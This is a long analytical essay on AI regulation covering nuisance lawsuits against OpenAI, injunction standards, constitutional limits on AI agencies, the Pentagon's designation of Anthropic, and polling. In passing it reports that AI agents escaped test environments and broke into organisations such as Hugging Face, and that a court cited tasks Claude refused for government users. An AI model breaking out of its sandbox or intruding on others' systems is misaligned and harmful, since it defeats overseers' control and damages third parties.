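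A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety, and a court can order the person responsible to end it. Traditional examples include a blocked road and a factory that poisons a river. In California, the interference must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. A judge weighs the seriousness of the interference against the social value of the activity that causes it.

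Bonta can point to harm that has already happened, which makes his case easier. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify such risks. OpenAI could reply that a break-in wrongs the organisation affected, not the public. The state's best answer is probably the number of incidents, more than 80 by its account, because a practice that repeatedly endangers anyone connected to the internet looks more like a public nuisance than a single break-in does.

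The nonprofits rely more on possible future harm. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance, but they require strong evidence. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill and dig up the waste, although regulators had approved the site and nobody had yet fallen ill. Experts had testified that the ground, which lay above an old coal mine, was likely to sink and release the chemicals. The court required a high probability of harm. In a separate opinion, Justice Howard Ryan argued that a lower probability should be enough if the harm would be severe.

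The nonprofits would have a serious argument under Ryan's approach, because the harm they fear is extreme, but under the majority's they would have to prove that catastrophe is highly probable. The nonprofits quote the developers' own leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Such remarks are useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but much weaker evidence of its size, because they are personal guesses about the whole future of AI. The landfill's opponents could show a judge the mine under the waste, and the nonprofits need a comparable account of how a specific practice at one company would lead to disaster.

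#### Lead paint and opioids

California's courts have applied nuisance law more broadly than most. In 2000, Santa Clara County sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier, and other cities and counties joined the suit. In 2014 a judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion towards removing the paint from homes. An appeals court upheld their liability in *People v. ConAgra* (2017) because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. But the court limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

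The ruling helps Bonta because he too accuses a company of knowingly creating a hazard while reassuring the public. It helps the nonprofits less because the lead in that case was already in people's houses.

Rhode Island's Supreme Court threw out a similar case in 2008, partly because the paint makers no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. OpenAI would struggle to use that defence because it ran the test environment, chose the safeguards and could switch off its agents. A developer that publishes its model's weights could use the defence more easily.

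Courts have ruled both ways in opioid lawsuits. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover marketing and selling a legal medicine. The same year, a California judge ruled for four drug makers because the counties suing them had not proved that misleading marketing caused improper prescriptions. But in 2022 a federal judge applying California law held the pharmacy chain Walgreens responsible for a nuisance in San Francisco because it had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that a state product-liability statute barred such nuisance claims, which overturned a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.

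Some of these disagreements are about proof and others are about how far nuisance law should reach, so the suits against OpenAI could fail in one state and succeed in another on the same facts. The California cases suggest that a plaintiff has a better chance when alleging a specific lapse, such as Walgreens' failure to carry out checks, than when complaining about an entire product. If so, Bonta's suit has a better chance than a request to stop all frontier development.

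### The test for an injunction

A judge who is asked to act before trial has to risk one of two mistakes. She may leave a dangerous practice in place for years, or she may stop a lawful business that later wins its case. Judge Richard Posner expressed the choice as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). If W is the plaintiff's chance of winning, the judge should grant the order when

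W × (harm to the plaintiff without the order) > (1 − W) × (harm to the defendant with the order)

State courts do not have to follow this formula, and judges seldom put numbers into it, but it shows why the breadth of an order matters. In a hypothetical case, the nonprofits have a 20% chance of winning, and a freeze until the end of the trial would cost the developers $50 billion. The freeze is justified only if it would prevent more than $200 billion of expected harm. If the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the judge must believe the freeze lowers its probability over that period by more than 20 percentage points.

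An order requiring isolated test environments and constant monitoring would be far easier to justify. If it cost OpenAI $200 million and the state had an even chance of winning, the order would need to prevent only $200 million of expected harm, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of the same catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points.

Governments also face an easier test for getting an injunction. Florida argues that because its consumer-protection statute expressly allows injunctions, the state has to show only that it will probably win, not that the public would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. California has a comparable rule. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), once a government enforcing such a statute shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. But if the defendant shows that the order would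 do it grave or irreparable harm, the court must compare the two harms. A company facing a ban on new models could almost certainly show such harm.

The nonprofits would get no such presumption. If they asked for an order before trial, they would usually have to post a bond to cover the developers' losses in case the order turned out to be wrong. California exempts public bodies from this requirement. The four nonprofits could not cover the losses of five of the world's most valuable companies, so they would probably have to wait for a final judgment unless the judge set a very low bond.

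### How a court would monitor its order

A judge can punish a company for contempt only if the order made clear what it had to do. An order to report every escape from a test environment within three days is clear enough, but an order to develop no "more capable" systems is too vague, because a model may improve at mathematics and get worse at something else. The judge would have to choose the tests of capability and decide whether a small update counts.

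In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked a federal court to cap the carbon dioxide emissions of five power companies and to lower the cap every year. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency authority over those emissions, which displaced the federal law of nuisance. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg added that judges lack the "scientific, economic, and technological resources" of an agency. They cannot commission studies or invite public comment on a draft rule, and different judges might set different caps.

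The decision does not block the AI suits, because they rest on state law, which the Court left open, and Congress has given no agency comparable power over frontier models. The plaintiffs are in a better position than the states were in 2011, because they can argue that no regulator is doing the job. Ginsburg's practical concern still applies, however. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to hear an Unfair Competition Law claim about nursing home staffing, because deciding it would have required the judge to do a health regulator's work. The five developers will probably cite that case. The nonprofits can answer that California had a department overseeing nursing homes but has none that sets safety standards for AI models.

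A court can get expert help by appointing an independent monitor, who inspects the company at the company's expense and reports to the judge. The monitor could check whether OpenAI's test environments are isolated and whether staff respond to alerts. That would be much more practical than monitoring a ban on self-improving models, which would require tracing how much of each research project was done by AI.

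Even simple orders can take years to carry out. In 2006 a federal judge ordered tobacco companies to publish statements correcting their claims about smoking. The companies appealed repeatedly over the wording, and the statements first appeared in newspapers in 2017.

### Documents, delay and settlement

Lawsuits are an effective way to force companies to reveal information. In the 1990s, states and private plaintiffs obtained millions of pages of tobacco companies' internal records, which showed how much the companies had known about addiction and disease. Similar efforts have begun with AI companies. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in August to keep everything related to the Hugging Face attack. A company that destroys records after such a letter risks severe court penalties.

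The process can be slow and uncertain. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A lawsuit gives him stronger tools, since a judge can order the company to hand over documents and its staff to testify. But a defendant can end the case by settling, as Character Technologies did, and the public may then never see the evidence.

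Plaintiffs can also sue without waiting for a legislature. Florida sued OpenAI while Congress was still debating its first frontier AI statute. The two sides then spent part of the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that the state called OpenAI's attempt to move it to federal court a delaying tactic. The lead-paint litigation lasted 19 years, and frontier developers now replace their models within months, so a judgment about one model may come after everyone has stopped using it.

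OpenAI said it announced its September pause in training on a Friday, three days before Florida requested an injunction, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. Bot Mutiny describes the pause as following the request, but the request cannot have caused a pause that was already in place. The earlier lawsuit may have influenced OpenAI.

The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counts violations. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 escapes as violations by each of OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misled customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The amount was that large because the company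 had sent out so many misleading messages.

A ruling also binds only the companies in the case. OpenAI's complaint that the states have singled it out has some merit, since Anthropic's models broke into other organisations too. An order that slowed only OpenAI could send customers to rivals with no better safeguards, as the race model would predict. The nonprofits avoid much of this problem by suing five developers together, though a sixth company or a Chinese one could continue its work. Florida and the eight other states are asking nine courts to consider many of the same claims, and OpenAI could receive nine different sets of orders.

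Settlement is the most likely way to resolve such lawsuits, and the tobacco litigation is the obvious model. Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994. By November 1998, the largest companies had promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and had agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. The states got this without proving that cigarettes were a public nuisance, a claim that a federal judge in Texas had rejected in 1997. The risk of losing in many courts at once was enough to make the companies settle. AI developers could similarly agree to outside inspections and incident reporting in every state, sooner than Congress could pass a law.

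But the public has little say in such an agreement. Attorneys general and company lawyers negotiate it in private, and it can protect the companies that sign it. After the tobacco settlement, states passed laws requiring cigarette makers that had not joined to pay money into escrow, partly to keep them from undercutting those that had. The settlement also left large gaps. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products until 2009, more than a decade later.

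## How courts and constitutions limit AI regulation

Courts decide claims against AI developers and whether a government may regulate those developers. In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration issued rules on cigarettes, but the Supreme Court struck them down in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) because Congress had not yet given the agency power over tobacco. An AI regulator could lose in the same way, and recent Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for federal agencies to win such cases.

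### What an agency can do under a broad statute

For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they must still respect any power that Congress has clearly delegated to the agency.

Suppose a federal law told developers to guard against "catastrophic risk", and the agency enforcing it decided that this included mass unemployment. A court would choose what it considered the best reading of the phrase, and the agency could easily lose. If Congress had instead told the agency to define the phrase by regulation and listed the harms it could include, the court would mostly check that the agency had kept to the list and explained its choices. The July text of the FRONTIER Act delegates authority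 in this legally safer way by letting an official raise the compute thresholds by regulation.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to move electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court said the phrase was too vague to authorize such a large change. By the same reasoning, the Federal Trade Commission could hardly use its general power over "unfair" business practices to license frontier models. Existing agencies can already deal with many harms, as critics of new AI laws point out, but they would probably need a new statute for the strongest measures.

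*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits how federal agencies can punish. The Securities and Exchange Commission had used its own tribunal to fine a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. An AI agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying about safety tests would therefore probably have to sue in federal court. It is less certain that fines for breaking a purely technical rule would require a jury, because in 1977 the Court let a workplace-safety agency impose penalties without one. This jury right does not bind the states, though California's SB 53 already requires the attorney general to go to court. A federal agency could still order a developer to correct a fault. *Jarkesy* did not address such orders, which matter more than fines when a model is currently dangerous.

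### Commissioners whom the president can fire

Congress has often tried to keep regulators out of politics by putting several commissioners in charge and letting the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump had fired two Democratic commissioners because he thought their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six justices sided with him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed the protection.

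Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that anyone who exercises such power must answer to the president. A federal AI commission with similar powers could not be independent either. The Court left open whether Congress can protect the independence of the Federal Reserve, or of bodies that exercise no executive power. An AI accident board that could only investigate and make recommendations would have a better claim to independence than a licensing agency, though its power to demand documents might weaken that claim.

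In the ABA Journal, Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, called some of the Court's language "exceptionally broad". She found it notable that the majority made no exception for the rules that protect ordinary civil servants from political dismissal. Other precedents still protect those employees, but if the Court overturned these too, a president could replace the engineers who test AI models as well as the officials who act on the results.

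Roberts argued that independence often just makes officials more obedient to Congress, and voters know whom to blame when a president is in charge. But an AI regulator would oversee only a few companies, so a president who controlled it could easily favour or punish particular ones. The ruling concerns only the federal government, so states can still create independent AI regulators if their own constitutions allow it.

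### Safety disclosures and model output as speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force a company to speak as well as laws that silence it. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and is not too burdensome. Courts review other compelled statements more strictly.

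The federal appeals court for California applied stricter review to two state laws in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their online services could expose children to harmful content. Both laws required companies to give opinions about controversial speech. A report that a model escaped from a test is much closer to a plain statement of fact. SB 53's requirement that developers explain how they assess catastrophic risk is harder to classify, because experts disagree about those risks.

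No court appears to have ruled on SB 53's disclosure rules. The closest case concerns AB 2013, another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That ruling gives SB 53 modest support at best, because it was preliminary and AB 2013 imposes a narrower duty.

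Courts have also not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Judge Conway declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech in the Garcia case, but the ruling came early in the case. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a platform's decisions might lose protection if its owners left them to an AI system that made its own judgements. But users have a right to receive information, so a law could violate the First Amendment even if neither the model nor its developer were speaking.

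Whether an AI rule survives a free-speech challenge depends largely on whether it regulates conduct or content. A requirement to isolate test environments from the internet regulates conduct, so a challenge to it would probably fail. A ban on false political statements regulates content, and in October 2024 a federal judge suspended most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material for that reason. Requiring models to refuse to explain how to build a biological weapon would also regulate content, but the government would have a far better justification. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court even let Congress ban expert advice to designated terrorist groups.

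Companies that publish their models' weights could argue that weights, like other computer code, are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Courts might uphold a limit on releasing weights that could help someone attack a power grid for the same reason.

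### State laws and the executive order

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list those the administration considers most burdensome and to deny some broadband funding to the states that passed them.

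The order did not cancel any state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but a president's instructions to his own officials do not have that status. After a ruling by the International Court of Justice, President George W. Bush told state courts to review the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him the power to displace state law. Federal agencies can displace state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

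The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. It could argue, for example, that SB 53 burdens trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, so it would probably survive that challenge unless a court found its burden on trade clearly excessive.

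In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the right to equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before any court ruled on that argument. Legislators had been trying to rewrite the law for some time, so the suit was at most one cause of the change. No court appears to have struck down a frontier AI law at the task force's request, but a state may soften a law to avoid the cost and uncertainty of defending it.

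### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Courts had their clearest chance to protect a developer from government pressure in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department's contracts for Anthropic's Claude models prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded access for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

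According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its models without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

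#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing within about a month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The designation before her could apply only if there was a risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin took this to mean hidden attacks, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

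The statute also required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. Lin found only boilerplate, repeated in six identical notices to congressional committees. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The day after the department finalised the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

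Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, and her order left the department free to end its contracts lawfully. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

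#### The Washington ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and in April refused to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

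This statute covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and worried that a defence system built on it might fail to respond. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

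| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What creates a supply-chain risk? | An adversary's covert sabotage or subversion | Any supplier's control over functions the department needs, whatever its motive |
| Did procedural errors matter? | Yes, because a proper process might have changed the decision | No, because it would not have changed the decision |
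| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no notice before the government acted | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation stands |

The statutes' different wording explains part of this disagreement, but not the conflicting findings about why the department acted. Anthropic has won protection from the measures that had no statutory basis, which could have cost it billions of dollars in revenue this year. It is still excluded from defence work, a narrower measure taken under a broadly worded statute.

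On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

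Both rulings concern what the government buys, where it has wide freedom to choose. A regulator's order could cut a developer off from all its customers, so judges might demand stronger reasons. But officials could present many decisions about frontier models as matters of national security, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that some judges would then be reluctant to interfere.

### Review in the European Union

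A developer that the European Commission fines under the AI Act normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Act lets EU judges cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They are more cautious about replacing the Commission's technical judgements with their own, but they check that its evidence is accurate, complete and able to support its conclusions.

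EU judges can also be strict about form. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for supervising their platforms, because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so the Commission could correct its mistake. A similar approach to AI would let a court enforce proper procedure without suddenly removing a safety rule.

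The EU has no equivalent of the *Slaughter* problem, since its treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments. But the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry, so it has a conflict of interest. Court review can also be very slow. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and the litigation lasted until 2024, when Intel won. A challenge does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a developer ordered to withdraw a model would have to ask the court to suspend the order temporarily.

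### Writing a law that survives in court

Vague wording in an AI statute could hurt both the public and developers. After *Loper Bright*, a judge may read a vaguely worded power more narrowly than the regulator needs. The D.C. Circuit's decision shows that officials can also apply a broad phrase to a company legislators may never have had in mind. Congress could reduce both risks by naming the dangers that justify each power and stating whether the regulator must prove bad intent.

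A statute could also require the regulator to make written findings before it acts, including the evidence of danger and why a milder measure would not work. Courts could then test those findings, but the two Anthropic rulings differ on what happens when officials skip a required step. The statute could settle this by making any order issued without the findings void, with a short exception for emergencies. It should also keep the officials who assess a model's risks separate from those who negotiate the government's contracts with its developer.

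The route of appeal needs equal care. The procurement act behind the Washington case gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The challenge to the other designation went to an ordinary trial court, so one dispute produced two conflicting judgments. Sending every challenge to a single court would avoid such conflicts, but a panel of three judges could then decide the matter for the whole country. A deadline for challenging the regulator's general rules would also help. Without one, a new company may be able to challenge a rule years after it was issued, as a truck stop did in *Corner Post* (2024) with a banking rule older than the business.

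Legislators usually add a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. Congress might give an AI regulator the power to suspend models only because independent commissioners would control that power. If a court then removed the commissioners' independence but left the power intact, the president would control it, much as he now controls the FTC, even though Congress never voted for that arrangement. Congress could avoid this by providing that the power lapses if the commissioners lose their independence, while duties to report incidents and keep records continue.

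## What the public, experts and AI companies say they want

Courts limit what legislators can do about AI, but voters and lobbyists have more influence over whether legislators act. Most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation. Their answers are less clear when pollsters mention the possible drawbacks of regulation or ask who should be in charge.

### Support for more regulation

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026. The centre asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount to regulate artificial intelligence". Of those surveyed, 68% said too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. Among Republicans, 58% said too little, compared with 80% of Democrats. The survey closed the day before OpenAI established that its own agents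 had probably attacked Hugging Face, so anger at OpenAI over the attack can't explain the result.

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Another 13% thought it was doing enough.

Many people also think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% said too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said the same, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

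International surveys also find that most people think AI regulation is necessary. In a KPMG study of 17 countries, published in February 2023, 71% held this view, as Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports. In a larger study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, carried out in 47 countries around the end of 2024, 70% did. Confidence that governments could regulate AI varied widely between countries in the 2023 study, from 45% in Britain and 49% in the United States to 86% in China, where people may be reluctant to criticise the government to a pollster.

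AI experts are about as worried as the public that regulation will be too weak. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed about 1,000 American experts, recruited mainly through AI conferences. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 56% worried more that the government would not go far enough than that it would go too far, compared with about six in ten members of the public. The experts were generally more positive about AI's effects, so dislike of the technology is unlikely to explain their answer. However, Pew didn't ask them to choose between audits, licences and lawsuits, and the survey predates the most capable current models.

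### What happens when a question includes a cost

David Byler, head of research at the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights, suggested in 2025 that most people see no downside to regulating AI because they do not work in the industry. "If you're a normal person going to a normal job, you don't lose anything," he said in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*. If he is right, support for regulation should fall when pollsters mention something people might lose from it.

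Several 2026 polls give a rough indication of what the public wants. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll on whether voters think regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a choice between strict and minimal regulation. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country such as China take the lead.

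| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, 1,002 voters, May | Protect the public | Promote innovation | 80% to 19% |
| Rutgers University, August | Strict regulation because of the risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
| Napolitan News Service, 1,000 voters, March | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation is the bigger risk | 43% to 33%, with 23% not sure |

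The gap between the top and bottom rows is partly due to people who were not sure. Among people who picked a side, the cautious answer gets 81%, 70% and 57%. Different firms ran these polls with different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would give randomly chosen halves of one sample different versions of the question. Still, strict rules seem to lose a good deal of support, though not their lead, when the question says China would win because of them.

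Mentioning China is not enough to produce that effect. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not mention that careful development might mean losing the race. Preferring careful development also does not necessarily mean supporting a law, since companies can be careful without one.

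Many people seem to want AI development to slow down and the United States to stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that respondents preferred to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Both are possible only if the American lead is large enough to allow a slowdown or China slows down too. In the May poll that Balara describes, voters split almost evenly on whether to coordinate with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%).

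#### What people know and what they fear

Most people do not claim to know much about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 34% said they knew "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". Half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the source of the worry. The poll relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge.

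Lack of knowledge affects poll answers more when the questions are about institutions. In Annenberg's February–March survey, 42% of people who had not used AI in the past month were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, compared with 28% of heavy users. Many of these unsure respondents would have been recorded as having an opinion if the survey had not offered a "not sure" option.

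People may also want regulation for reasons that frontier AI laws do not address. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* finds that voters asked which worries them more, economic disruption or loss of human control, lean towards economic disruption. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk and would not protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. Legislators can fairly cite general polls as public backing for such a law on hacking and human control, but should not assume that most voters had such a law in mind.

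### Whom people trust to do it

Americans want more AI regulation but do not expect the government to do it well. When Pew asked how much confidence people had in the U.S. government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively", 5% said a great deal or quite a bit, while 67% said not too much or none, up from 62% in August 2024. Confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly was slightly higher, with 8% having at least quite a bit and 59% having little or none.

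Other polls also found distrust of government and AI companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that two-thirds of respondents held that view in May. In the same poll, 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, although 71% thought they were also trying to make scientific and medical advances (CBS News, 2026). About four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI.

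People can consistently want more regulation from a government they distrust, since they may have little confidence in it because it has done so little. But a regulator that most people expect to fail will have trouble defending an unpopular decision, such as delaying a medical AI system. Pew's two questions do not cover courts or independent auditors, so they cannot show whether people would trust those more.

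Which overseer people prefer depends on the options a poll gives them. Annenberg offered two, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Fox's December poll also offered the technology industry, which got 28%, ahead of state governments at 26%, Congress at 24% and the president at 11%. In May, Fox let people assign "a great deal of responsibility" to several bodies, and 54% assigned it to the industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. Voters may reasonably want companies to be responsible for their products and a government to check on them, but they can't express both views when a question allows only one answer.

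Groups with a stake in the answer also pay for polls. A June 2025 survey for TechNet, a technology industry group, found that most voters preferred a national framework to state-led regulation, RCR Wireless reports. Six months later, Demand Progress, which campaigns against what it calls AI deregulation, commissioned a survey of 2,257 likely voters. It found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to stop Republicans from blocking state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Both results can be accurate, since a voter might like a single national law in principle but object to cancelling state laws before one exists.

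The University of Maryland tested specific policies more than most pollsters did. It surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 and showed them arguments on both sides. Between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments against regulating, such as the risk of stifling innovation, and between 77% and 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance, so at least a third agreed with arguments on both sides. After seeing the arguments, 79% supported government certification of AI systems and 78% supported government audits of systems already in use, including majorities in both parties.

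These responses are good evidence that the public would accept certification and audits, which matters for a law that has to survive changes of government, but they are not evidence that either measure would work. New York City's hiring law required audits, and few of the employers that researchers checked had posted one. Respondents cannot know whether an agency will have enough engineers or companies will find a way around the law's definitions.

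### What the 2026 exit poll measured

After the congressional elections of 3 November, many commentators cited an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, breaks this down into 23% crucial and 33% major.

Exit polls are estimates too. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, explains that CNN's exit poll combines interviews at polling places with thousands conducted before election day, and that analysts later adjust the results to match the vote count. The wording of the question is a bigger problem than a few points of error, which would not change the overall finding here.

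Published accounts of the survey question disagree on its subject. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as AI and data centres, whereas Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a similar result for "AI data centers". Voters could have answered "crucial" because they were worried about rogue AI agents, were worried about their electricity bills, or wanted a data centre for the jobs.

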